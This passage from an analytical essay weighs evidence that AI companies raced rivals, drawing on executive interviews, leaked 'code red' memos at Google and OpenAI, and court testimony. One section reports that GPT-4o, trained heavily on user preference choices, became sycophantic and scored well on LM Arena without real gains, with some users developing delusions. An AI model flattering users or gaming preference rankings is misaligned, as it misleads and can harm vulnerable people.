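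He had a commercial reason to say it whether or not it was true. American technology shares had fallen that Monday, partly because DeepSeek seemed to show that good AI needed less computing power than investors had assumed. A customer who expects something better from OpenAI within weeks is less likely to switch.

### Zuckerberg and Musk

In an interview for the *Access* podcast on September 18, 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the competitive pressure without discussing a particular competitor. He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. But he said that if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", that would be unfortunate but still better than the alternative, because "the risk is higher on the other side". Molla's *Zuckerberg*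 puts Meta's planned spending on American data centers and infrastructure at $600 billion through 2028.

The alternative was to build too slowly and, if superintelligence (AI smarter than people) came early, be "out of position" for the most important technology in history, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and there is a one in four chance that it comes early. The average waste is then $150 billion, so the bet makes sense if being out of position would cost Meta more than $600 billion, which is not an absurd figure for a company of its size.

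Zuckerberg names no rival in the quoted passages, so they fall just short of an admission of rivalry, although being out of position implies that a competitor is in position. The passages also concern construction, not the launch of any model. In these passages, he uses "risk" for what might happen to "a company like Meta" and does not consider the risk of a faulty superintelligence.

In July 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote publicly that no company had released anything as good as Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, and conceded, "I was clearly wrong," as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. In August he shared a user's post celebrating that xAI's Grok 4.6 had tied Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 59 on an index of how well models carry out multi-step tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic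 AI benchmark* (2026).

By September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about equal to Opus 5.0 but not to 5.1. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) that he thought Grok 4.9 might match Fable and Grok 5 might beat everything. On November 10 he said that Grok 4.8, still unreleased, would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, a remark covered in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He again predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Anthropic within months.

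Musk was speaking against his interests by talking down a product before selling it, so the concession is probably sincere. He didn't risk much, though, because anyone could soon have compared the two models, and he also forecast that Grok 5 would win. Anthropic also rents computing power from xAI, so Musk was praising a customer. As evidence about racing, the posts show that he watches Anthropic's version numbers very closely, but he doesn't say that its progress changed any of xAI's launch dates or tests.

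### Do challengers boast while incumbents deny?

The later remarks don't fit well with the pattern that Nadella's taunt and Pichai's dismissive reply suggest, in which the company that is behind talks about the race and the company that is ahead pretends there isn't one.

| Speaker | Position at the time | What he did | Kind of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, February 2023 | Far behind in search | Boasted | Rivalry |
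| Pichai, 2023 and 2024 | Ahead in search, behind in chatbots | Denied | None |
| Altman, January 2025 | Ahead in chatbots | Praised the rival, promised earlier launches | Rivalry and timing |
| Zuckerberg, September 2025 | Behind | Said he feared being late | Rivalry only by implication |
| Pichai, October 2025 | Catching up in chatbots | Credited OpenAI with going first | Rivalry, with a hint about timing |
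| Brin, December 2025 | Catching up in chatbots | Called Google's caution a mistake | Rivalry |
| Musk, July to November 2026 | Behind | Mostly conceded, once boasted | Rivalry |

Only the first two rows follow the rule, and the rule was based on them. Altman led the chatbot market and made the frankest statement about a competitor's effect on his launches. Musk was behind and mostly said so. The rule is also too easy to defend against counterexamples, because a company can be an incumbent in one market and a challenger in another. Google was the incumbent in search but a challenger in chatbots, so Pichai's denials in 2023 could be counted either way.

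Each of these remarks was useful to the speaker when he made it. Nadella had a product to launch, Altman had nervous customers, and Zuckerberg had enormous spending to justify. Google's leaders were most willing to discuss losing the first round once they thought they were winning a later one. Pichai credited OpenAI shortly before releasing Gemini 3. Two months after Brin's talk, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) about a "golden era" of discovery and fast product launches. An executive whose company is in trouble today may have far less reason to make such admissions, even with just as much to admit.

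The table's seven rows can't establish much, and reporters influenced which remarks appear in it. Patel asked Nadella about Google and then asked Pichai about Nadella, and dull remarks about competitors don't make headlines. A fair test would need every interview these men gave, including those in which nobody mentioned a rival.

The last column contains no admission about safety. The only launch that any of these executives said he had rushed was Google Glass, a wearable computer. Brin brought it up at Stanford when a student asked how to avoid repeating earlier mistakes. He had tried to sell it before it was cheap or polished enough. He explained that once a company announces a product, outside expectations and expenses grow until it has to deliver by a certain date, whether or not the work is done. He wasn't talking about AI and didn't mention a competitor, but he gave the clearest description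 of launch pressure of any of these executives.

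## Leaked memos and recordings, including the two code reds

None of the executives in those interviews admitted to cutting safety work. Google came closer to admitting it in an internal slide presentation from the winter of 2022–23.

### Google's code red

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, Grant and Metz of the New York Times, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The reporters compared this to pulling the fire alarm. Pichai had joined meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products until its conference in May. It also wanted staff to build image tools like OpenAI's DALL-E.

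The Trust and Safety staff might have made the new products safer by getting involved earlier. Moving them might also have left fewer people to do the checking. Grant and Metz didn't report which happened.

Google was also rushing to build a product that could hurt its own business. Digital ads had brought in more than 80% of its revenue the year before, and people have little reason to click on an ad when a chatbot answers their question in a few sentences. A company would be unlikely to rush out such a product unless it expected a competitor to release one anyway.

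In January 2023 the New York Times published a second article, reprinted by Khaleej Times, after its reporters had seen the slides and spoken to people who knew of the plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, held several meetings with executives in December at Pichai's invitation. They reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot.

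The count of 20 products overstates Google's response to ChatGPT, because not all of them were replies to it. The slides included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a tool for viewing shoes in 3D and a green-screen feature for YouTube. A panel of executives reviewed plans for the May conference less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so engineers had probably already started some of the products. ChatGPT may still have changed the products' priority or launch dates.

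### Who used the words "code red"?

Grant and Metz attributed the code red to "Google's management", while the January article named Pichai. The reporters did not say in either article whether the phrase came from a document, the recording or a person. In April, a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) attributed the code red to "senior leadership".

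On March 31, 2023, Hard Fork host Casey Newton asked Pichai what a code red is, and Pichai laughed and answered, "I did not issue a code red," according to the transcript of *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). He added that other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red" and that employees might use the phrase "to get stuff done". At the end of the episode, Newton was still wondering who ordered the code red.

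Pichai disputes only the label "code red" and the claim that he came up with it. In the same answer, he says he was pooling the company's resources and "definitely asking teams to move with urgency", which is most of what a code red means. Newton had heard that the code red tied many employees' promotions and bonuses to AI goals. Nobody has established who first used the term.

Whether the phrase counts as an admission depends partly on who wrote it. If Pichai did, Google's chief executive was calling a rival's product an emergency, but if a lower-level manager used it to get a faster reply from another team, it is closer to office slang. Later accounts often ignore the question of authorship. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, attributes the code red to Pichai without mentioning his denial. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code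 red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company* describes a company-wide order to pause existing projects and focus entirely on AI, which goes well beyond the reassignments that Grant and Metz reported.

### Faster reviews and a new level of risk

The January article in Khaleej Times reported that Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews and "recalibrate" the amount of risk it was willing to take.

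Newton asked Pichai on Hard Fork whether safety checks still applied in the Green Lane. Pichai said that a large company creates bottlenecks when many of its parts move at once, and that Google was only trying to avoid bureaucracy. He said its commitment to privacy, safety and responsible AI would be "unwavering", and that Google could have released some of its products earlier.

This is a reasonable defense of a fast track. Suppose a product waits 25 days for a review that takes five. Google could move AI products to the front of the queue and save 25 days without dropping any checks. But shortening the queue doesn't require a company to accept more risk or let developers review themselves, and Newton's question didn't cover those two plans.

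In the slides, Google also set different standards for different products. For the search chatbot, its priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb rather than prevent hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation, for instance by blocking certain words. Pichai made much the same distinction between Search and Bard when he spoke to Patel that May, so he seems to have been describing an existing policy rather than inventing an excuse.

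Google's own analysis at the time found that its tools were worse than both OpenAI's tools and people at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent material. The figures for OpenAI's tools came from OpenAI. The main risks Google listed were legal: copyright, privacy and antitrust.

The plan to "recalibrate" comes close to an admission about safety, because Google seems to have been reserving the right to relax its safeguards. The main weakness of this evidence is that the reporters quoted only one word of the plan. "Recalibrate" could mean accepting less risk, although that is hard to believe of a company that was speeding up its approvals. The link to ChatGPT also comes from the reporters and their sources, not from any quoted slide.

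Google employees later gave Bloomberg a similar account. According to Insurance Journal, they said management changed its "appetite for risk" that December and decided the public might forgive faults in products Google called "experiments". On Hard Fork, Pichai said of Bard, "It was an experiment." He also cited Bard's small model as evidence of care, then promised to replace it with a more capable one "pretty soon, maybe as this goes live".

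An anonymous former employee gives the harshest account. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, this person recalls Google deciding, in effect, "We don't care about bias, ethics", except for a few kinds of content that were harmful or could hurt the company's image. The person also says that the focus of risk assessments had shifted from the effect on users to the risk to the business. This second claim is consistent with the legal risks listed in the slides.

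The first claim fits badly with what happened next. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that when Google fully released its Gemini model in early 2024, the image generator drew Black Vikings and Nazis because Google had tried too hard to prevent toxic images. A company that had stopped caring about bias would probably not have made that mistake. The claim and the report could both be true if Google added a crude safeguard and didn't take the time to test it. However, the former employee was paraphrasing a decision, and no executive is on record describing it that way.

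### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. On Monday, December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Goldman, who relied on a report by The Information, a technology news site.

Altman's memo told staff to postpone advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo. Staff were to work instead on ChatGPT's speed, reliability, personalization and the range of questions it could answer. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation to the priorities. A later Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues adds an eight-week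 pause for the video generator Sora; Low (2025) reposted it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

ChatGPT was still far ahead of Gemini at the time. Kahn and colleagues cite preliminary figures of 5.84 billion visits to ChatGPT's website in November and 1.35 billion to Gemini's. But Gemini's visits had grown by 14% in a month, while ChatGPT's had fallen for the second time that year. By one estimate, OpenAI had 27% of the business market and Anthropic had 40%. OpenAI disputed the estimate, pointing out that the firm behind it had invested in Anthropic.

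OpenAI's leaders soon played down the alarm. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Altman called code reds "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Bloomberg that OpenAI used them to focus on one topic and had declared them before (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as expecting them "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time". If each lasted eight weeks, OpenAI would be under a code red for 15% to 31% of the year, though this one was longer than usual because of the holidays.

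Altman had reason to exaggerate the threat in the memo, since he wanted engineers to drop their own projects. He also had reason to minimize it afterwards, since he wanted to reassure investors. According to Goldman, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. The threat was probably smaller than the memo suggested and larger than he later said.

Altman also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had declared a code red over DeepSeek earlier in 2025. Altman's cheerful post on X that January didn't mention an emergency, so OpenAI evidently reacted more strongly in private than in public.

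Altman compares competitors to pandemics, in which early action counts for far more than late action. According to Kahn and colleagues, he has also said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." A company that follows this rule has to react before it knows how serious a threat is. Keegan reports in *Altman* that within two weeks of the memo, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared". If several companies follow the same rule, each will sometimes speed up in response to a threat that turns out to be small, and the others will then have to decide whether to respond.

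### Did the code red set the date for GPT-5.2?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Max Schwarzer, who leads later-stage training at OpenAI, told reporters at the same briefing that the company had planned the release for a long time, according to VentureBeat.

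She is almost certainly right that the code red didn't produce the model, because ten days is too short to build one. Business customers, including Notion and Zoom, had been trying it for "several weeks", so a working version existed before December 1. Altman had also promised a new reasoning model for the following week in his memo, which suggests that OpenAI had chosen the approximate date by then.

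Gemini 3 could still have been a cause. Google released it about two weeks before the memo, so OpenAI could have changed its schedule in between without declaring a code red. "Several weeks" before the launch could mean three weeks, which would be November 20, just after Gemini 3 came out, or five weeks, which would be November 6, before it did. Even if customers were testing the model before Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI could still have moved the launch date afterward.

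The Journal report in Low gives a reason for doubt. It appeared two days before the launch, and its unnamed sources said executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay the model to improve it. This is compatible with Simo's statement, because OpenAI could have set the date months earlier, had doubts about it in late November and then refused to move it because Google was ahead. In that case the code red wouldn't have brought the release forward, but competition would still have prevented a delay.

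A statement counts as an admission about timing only if it comes from someone speaking for the company, and OpenAI's executives said the opposite. The employees' request may not have been about safety, since "better" could mean fewer dangerous answers but could just as well mean better spreadsheets. The customer trials don't resolve this, because the customers reported on how well the model used software tools and wrote code, not on whether it could help someone do harm. Simo told reporters that OpenAI releases models only when it is "confident that the safety protocols have been followed", but that statement doesn't specify how much time the protocols allowed.

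### Altman's request for "better use of user signals"

A different part of the memo bears most directly on safety. According to the Journal report in Low, Altman wrote that the top priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that OpenAI should lead rankings such as LM Arena. LM Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two models and choose the better answer. OpenAI had been showing ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and had trained models to produce the kind that people preferred.

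Training a model on users' choices between answers improves its score on LM Arena, which also measures what people pick when they see two answers side by side. It doesn't necessarily make the model more capable or more honest. If someone asks whether to spend their savings on a restaurant, and one answer praises the plan while the other lists its flaws, many people will choose the praise. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained heavily on user choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. They also raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump".

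Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. By spring 2025, GPT-4o had become so sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear) that some users developed delusions during long conversations. OpenAI declared a "code orange" and put more resources into the problem. Families later sued, accusing OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. It is still disputed how far chatbots cause such crises rather than attract people who are already ill. OpenAI has said that hundreds of thousands of users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

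So in December, to catch up with a rival, Altman asked for more from a method that had contributed to OpenAI's best-known safety failure. This is troubling, but it is not an admission about safety. "Better use" may have meant more careful use, and OpenAI says it had changed its training so that user feedback no longer carried too much weight. As Kahn noted, the company also reported that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

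OpenAI declared a second code orange in October 2025, this time to speed up ChatGPT's growth. The first had been for sycophancy, and the company also declared a code red that year over Gemini 3. It therefore used the same system of alarms for both its models' behavior and competition. The colors may reflect how many employees OpenAI had to reassign rather than how much harm it expected.

### The two code reds side by side

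| | Google, 2022–23 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ChatGPT, a new kind of product | Gemini 3, a better version of a familiar one |
| Who declared it | Unclear; Pichai denies that he did | Altman, who discussed it openly |
| Documents behind the reports | A memo, a recording and slides | A memo |
| Where staff went | From many departments to new AI products | From side projects to ChatGPT |
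| Planned length | Until the May conference | Eight weeks |
| First launch afterwards | Bard, announced in February | GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo |
| What staff heard about safety | Priorities for each kind of product, faster reviews and more tolerance of risk | No safety measure among the reported priorities |

During its code red, Google added products, which meant its safety staff had to finish more reviews in less time. OpenAI used its own code red to postpone several products, including a health agent that could have done real damage if it had given bad advice. Postponing launches may give testers more time, at least for the delayed products.

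Safety comes up more in the reports about Google, which makes Google look worse, but this may reflect what the reporters had to work from. Reporters covering Google had seen a long presentation that discussed product reviews, while those covering OpenAI were describing a short call to action. Altman could have written a paragraph about safety that nobody thought worth quoting, and OpenAI may also have had a presentation like Google's that nobody leaked.

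### Other leaks

In February 2023, Google told its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023). This admission of rivalry makes Pichai's later claim that competitors were "noise" hard to take literally. Fortune also quotes a leaked recording of a staff meeting at which Thomas Kurian, Google's cloud chief, complained that other companies were "taking shots at us saying that we are late to market". He told employees that this was "the very first minute of a new game".

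Pressure to hurry can also come from employees. A press report from early 2023, which the blog Kowatek reposted, describes memos in which Meta employees urged the company to speed up its process for approving AI. At OpenAI in 2025, by contrast, some employees wanted a delay, but executives refused.

Kahn and colleagues, citing other media, report that by late 2025 Brin was working full-time at Google and urging staff to work longer hours. They also report that Anthropic's Claude had set off one of OpenAI's earlier code reds.

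In a 2026 leak reported by The Information, Altman told staff that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model in a similar way in April. Altman described OpenAI's arrangement as the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, so he still wanted speed, but a government request, rather than a competitor, had changed the schedule and slowed the release.

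### From the memo to the newspaper

A leaked memo is good evidence of what managers told their staff but much weaker evidence of what the staff then did, because staff can ignore announced plans or cut corners that no manager mentioned in writing. Altman had promised a reasoning model and better images in his memo, and outsiders could check this within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and a new image model on December 16. But they couldn't check whether a reviewer in Google's Green Lane had skipped anything.

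Press accounts of the leaked memos also differ in their details. Goldman places Altman's warning to staff of "rough vibes" ahead in a memo from the week before the code red, while Kahn and colleagues, writing for the same magazine two weeks later, place it in the code red memo itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman didn't specify which fixes should come first, although other outlets published lists of them.

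Selective leaking distorts the picture more than these slips do. Suppose a company's managers write 100 memos, 10 alarming and 90 dull. If employees leak 30% of the alarming memos and 1% of the dull ones, reporters will receive about three alarming memos and one dull one. Someone who read only the leaks would think that three-quarters of the company's memos were alarming, when the true share is a tenth. A memo that gave testers two more weeks would probably count as dull, and so be unlikely to leak.

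Leakers also have their own motives. An employee who fears that the company is moving too fast will pass on evidence of haste, and one who has just lost a favorite project may pass on evidence of confusion. Executives can benefit from leaks too. In his memo, Altman claimed that OpenAI's next model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, and the claim reached the press nine days before the model went on sale. This gave OpenAI free publicity, though there is no evidence that the company arranged the leak.

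Altman must have expected outsiders to read the memo, so it was in practice a public statement. OpenAI had about 3,200 employees, and if each had a one in a thousand chance of passing a memo to a reporter, the chance that at least one would was about 96%. Google's slides, which listed unreleased products and legal risks, probably had a smaller audience, so they are better evidence of what its managers thought.

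## Testimony and documents from court cases

Lawsuits can force executives to testify and companies to hand over internal emails. Nadella testified on October 2, 2023, in the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. He sounded much less confident than he had eight months earlier, when he made his remark about making Google dance. Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* quotes him as attributing his earlier comments to "the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share".

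*Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023) reports that Nadella also denied that AI had shifted Bing's market share dramatically. He said downloads of the new Bing app were not "something you write home about". GeekWire cites supporting figures from StatCounter, a web traffic tracker, which put Bing at 3% and Google above 90% that September.

Nadella also argued that AI could make Google even stronger through what he called a "vicious cycle". Phones and browsers come with Google as the default, so most people search there, and Google could spend the profits on exclusive deals with publishers. Google could then train its models on articles that Microsoft couldn't use, which would bring Google still more users.

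Nadella's two accounts each suited their audience. In February, he wanted people to try Bing and investors to believe in it. In October, he was testifying before a judge who could strike down the deal that made Google the default in Apple's Safari browser. The Information pointed out that Microsoft could then try to win that place for Bing. Both Microsoft and the government stood to benefit if the judge believed that even OpenAI's technology couldn't weaken Google's hold on search.

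Google, like Microsoft, told the court roughly the opposite of what its chief executive had told the public. In May, Pichai had dismissed Microsoft's challenge as "noise", but in court Google argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT had made search more competitive. Google was accused of running a monopoly, so it had an interest in showing the judge that it faced strong competitors.

Nadella's two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because he described a hope in February and a result in October. Microsoft could make Google spend heavily on AI without gaining any market share itself. The threat of a perjury charge gives a witness good reason to be accurate about Bing's share, which lawyers can check, but it hardly affects how he describes his own past mood. Testifying in court therefore didn't make Nadella's description of his mood as "exuberance" more reliable.

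### Why did Google hold back its chatbot?

Google and the government agreed at trial that Google had kept its chatbot technology from the public for years. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes the two sides' competing explanations. The government had to show that Google's conduct harmed consumers, which it could do by proving that Google had deliberately delayed better technology. Similar arguments had helped the government break up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

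Google relied on testimony from its executives. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology to users because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". Google had kept developing it "behind the covers". Pandu Nayak, the top executive for search quality, said Google had begun using newer machine learning in search only in 2015, and that letting such models do all the ranking of results would be risky.

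The government used testimony and documents to argue that Google had long had the people and technology for AI search. In the government's account, Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, then immediately issued a "code red" order to put generative AI into every major product. The dates don't fit this account perfectly, since reports of the code red came out before Microsoft launched the new Bing. The government concluded that Google had been protecting its search monopoly.

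A company in Google's position could have had both motives. Suppose it earns 100 a year from search ads, and a chatbot would earn 30 but draw away searches worth 50. With no competitor, launching the chatbot cuts its earnings from 100 to 80, so it waits, however safe the chatbot is. If a competitor then launches one and takes those searches anyway, the company earns 50 if it waits and 80 if it launches.

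Adding an expected loss of 10 from wrong or offensive answers doesn't change the company's decisions. It still waits when it has no competitor (100 is better than 70) and still launches when it has one (70 is better than 50). An executive who worried only about bad answers and a colleague who worried only about ads would have agreed to wait in 2021. After ChatGPT they should have disagreed, because a wrong answer does no less harm when a competitor is giving wrong answers too. Google's sudden speed therefore counts in the government's favor.

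Google's explanation, as Pichai has given it, is that by 2023 users were ready for a technology with known faults, which would reduce the harm. In October 2023 Google was offering AI answers in search only to people in three countries who had opted in, and with a warning. Those limits fit Google's explanation, but the quick release of Bard fits the government's better. A document from before ChatGPT in which someone at Google gave a reason for waiting would be better evidence than either side's later testimony, but Alba and Nylen quote none.

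Judge Amit Mehta could decide the case without settling Google's motives, since it centered on the billions Google paid each year for default placement. The government's lawyers wanted to show that competition makes companies release AI sooner, the effect that an admission about timing describes, and they considered Google's delay in releasing AI harmful to consumers. But someone who thinks companies release AI too early could accept all of the government's facts and conclude that the monopoly had been useful.

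### Kevin Scott's email about Google

A much older document from the same case, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is an email exchange from June 12, 2019 about the leading AI labs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and Google's labs while they were competing to build the best game-playing systems. He called this "a mistake" and wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models.

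Scott explained that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google language model, because its computing infrastructure wasn't up to the job. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, which gave it a year to put the model into products and begin work on larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Scott thought Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

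Nadella replied to the email the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits the exchange with ultimately starting Microsoft's investment in AI, though Nadella's wording suggests that he had already made up his mind and was pleased to have the argument in writing for Hood, who controlled the money.

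Scott seems to have been arguing for a large investment, so he had some reason to make Google look frightening. Still, he admitted to his bosses that he had misjudged the field, and they could check his figure of six months. He also wrote the email almost five years before the public saw it. According to OODA Loop (2024), it came out on April 30, 2024, after media organizations got involved.

Google probably introduced the email, because its exhibit number, DX0680, begins with the letters American lawyers usually give to a defendant's exhibits. The email would have helped Google's case, since Scott blamed Microsoft's weakness on its own infrastructure rather than on Google's deal with Apple. Redactions cover most of the four pages. In the visible parts, Scott explains why Microsoft should spend more but mentions no launch date or safety test.

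### "Win this race" at Meta

TechCrunch's *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI's GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025) describes internal Meta messages that a court unsealed in January 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about the training of Meta's Llama models. In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, wrote to the researcher Hugo Touvron, "Our goal needs to be GPT-4." He added that 64,000 GPUs (the chips that train models) were on their way and that Meta needed to "learn how to build frontier and win this race". He called Mistral, a French company that, like Meta, publishes its models, "peanuts for us".

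Al-Dahle wrote to a colleague that he wanted to beat GPT-4, whereas Zuckerberg named no competitor in the quoted parts of his *Access* interview two years later. GPT-4 had already been on the market for seven months when Al-Dahle wrote, so his message is about catching up. It doesn't show that Meta changed the release date or testing of any model.

The authors who sued could use such messages to suggest a motive, because a company in a hurry has a reason to take training data without asking. But Sookman (2025) reports that in June 2025 the judge granted Meta summary judgment on fair use. He found Meta's use of the thirteen authors' works "highly transformative", so they needed a decisive win on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for their books. The ruling did not depend on whether Meta wanted to beat OpenAI, which is not illegal.

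### Musk against OpenAI

The richest collection of documents about the early race comes from Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and contributed $38 million, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge.

OpenAI began as a response to Google, and its founders gave safety as their reason for competing. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Pretrial evidence showed that he and Altman had agreed to build AI more safely than profit-driven companies such as Google and Facebook.

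That plan soon required a great deal of money. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, much of Musk's testimony concerned the founders' search for enough funding to compete with Google and other for-profit developers. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury a for-profit structure was the only way to raise that money. The trial shows how a rivalry that began over safety became commercial, as OpenAI needed investors to keep up with Google and investors expect products and profits.

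Entries from Brockman's diary that came out in the case complicate this account. He wrote, "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit" and "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The founders may have had both motives, and they probably could not have said how much each one mattered.

OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Musk was the one who wanted a race. In his opening statement, William Savitt told jurors that Musk cared about beating Google and not about OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, supported this with testimony about a staff meeting in February 2018. He said Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared that another company would develop it first and misuse it, American Bazaar (2026) reported. Achiam objected to the rushed timeline.

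Musk's reported fear that Google would misuse AGI is an example of what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called enmity. In their formula for two teams that know nobody's capability, with µ at 1, a team that considers a rival's success half as bad as a disaster takes every precaution. If it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster, its safety level drops from 1 to 0.5. Musk's reported reasoning is therefore more dangerous than a wish for market share, though it sounds nobler, because a person who thinks Google would misuse AGI can justify almost any shortcut as the responsible choice.

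Achiam works for OpenAI and was recalling a meeting from eight years earlier, but Musk's own words support part of his account. In an email to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind" (Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). OpenAI claimed that Musk derided employees who focused on safety as "jackasses". When asked whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee that, Musk said it was possible, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*.

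Musk testified that his AI company, xAI, was "technically a competitor" to OpenAI but a much smaller one. He also said it probably wouldn't be the first to reach AGI (Robertson, 2026). Like Nadella in 2023, he had reason to play down his company's position in court, since jurors might have less sympathy for a plaintiff who was suing a close competitor for more than $100 billion. But xAI's owner, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have preferred to hear that xAI was winning. Because Musk's testimony also worked against him with investors, it deserves more trust than Nadella's.

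No court has decided what the trial's public exhibits prove about who was racing or why. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though Fortune (2026) quotes the judge as saying that there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never reached OpenAI's defense that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival.

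### Accusations from Florida and California

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman on June 1, two weeks after the verdict, blames ChatGPT's harms on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". The entries it quotes from Brockman's diary don't fit that phrase well, since they are about making money and leaving the nonprofit model and do not mention a competitor.

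Another of Florida's allegations would matter much more if proved. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, and tested the model for a week instead of months. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit over GPT-4o's effect on a user's mental health, similarly alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" because of competition.

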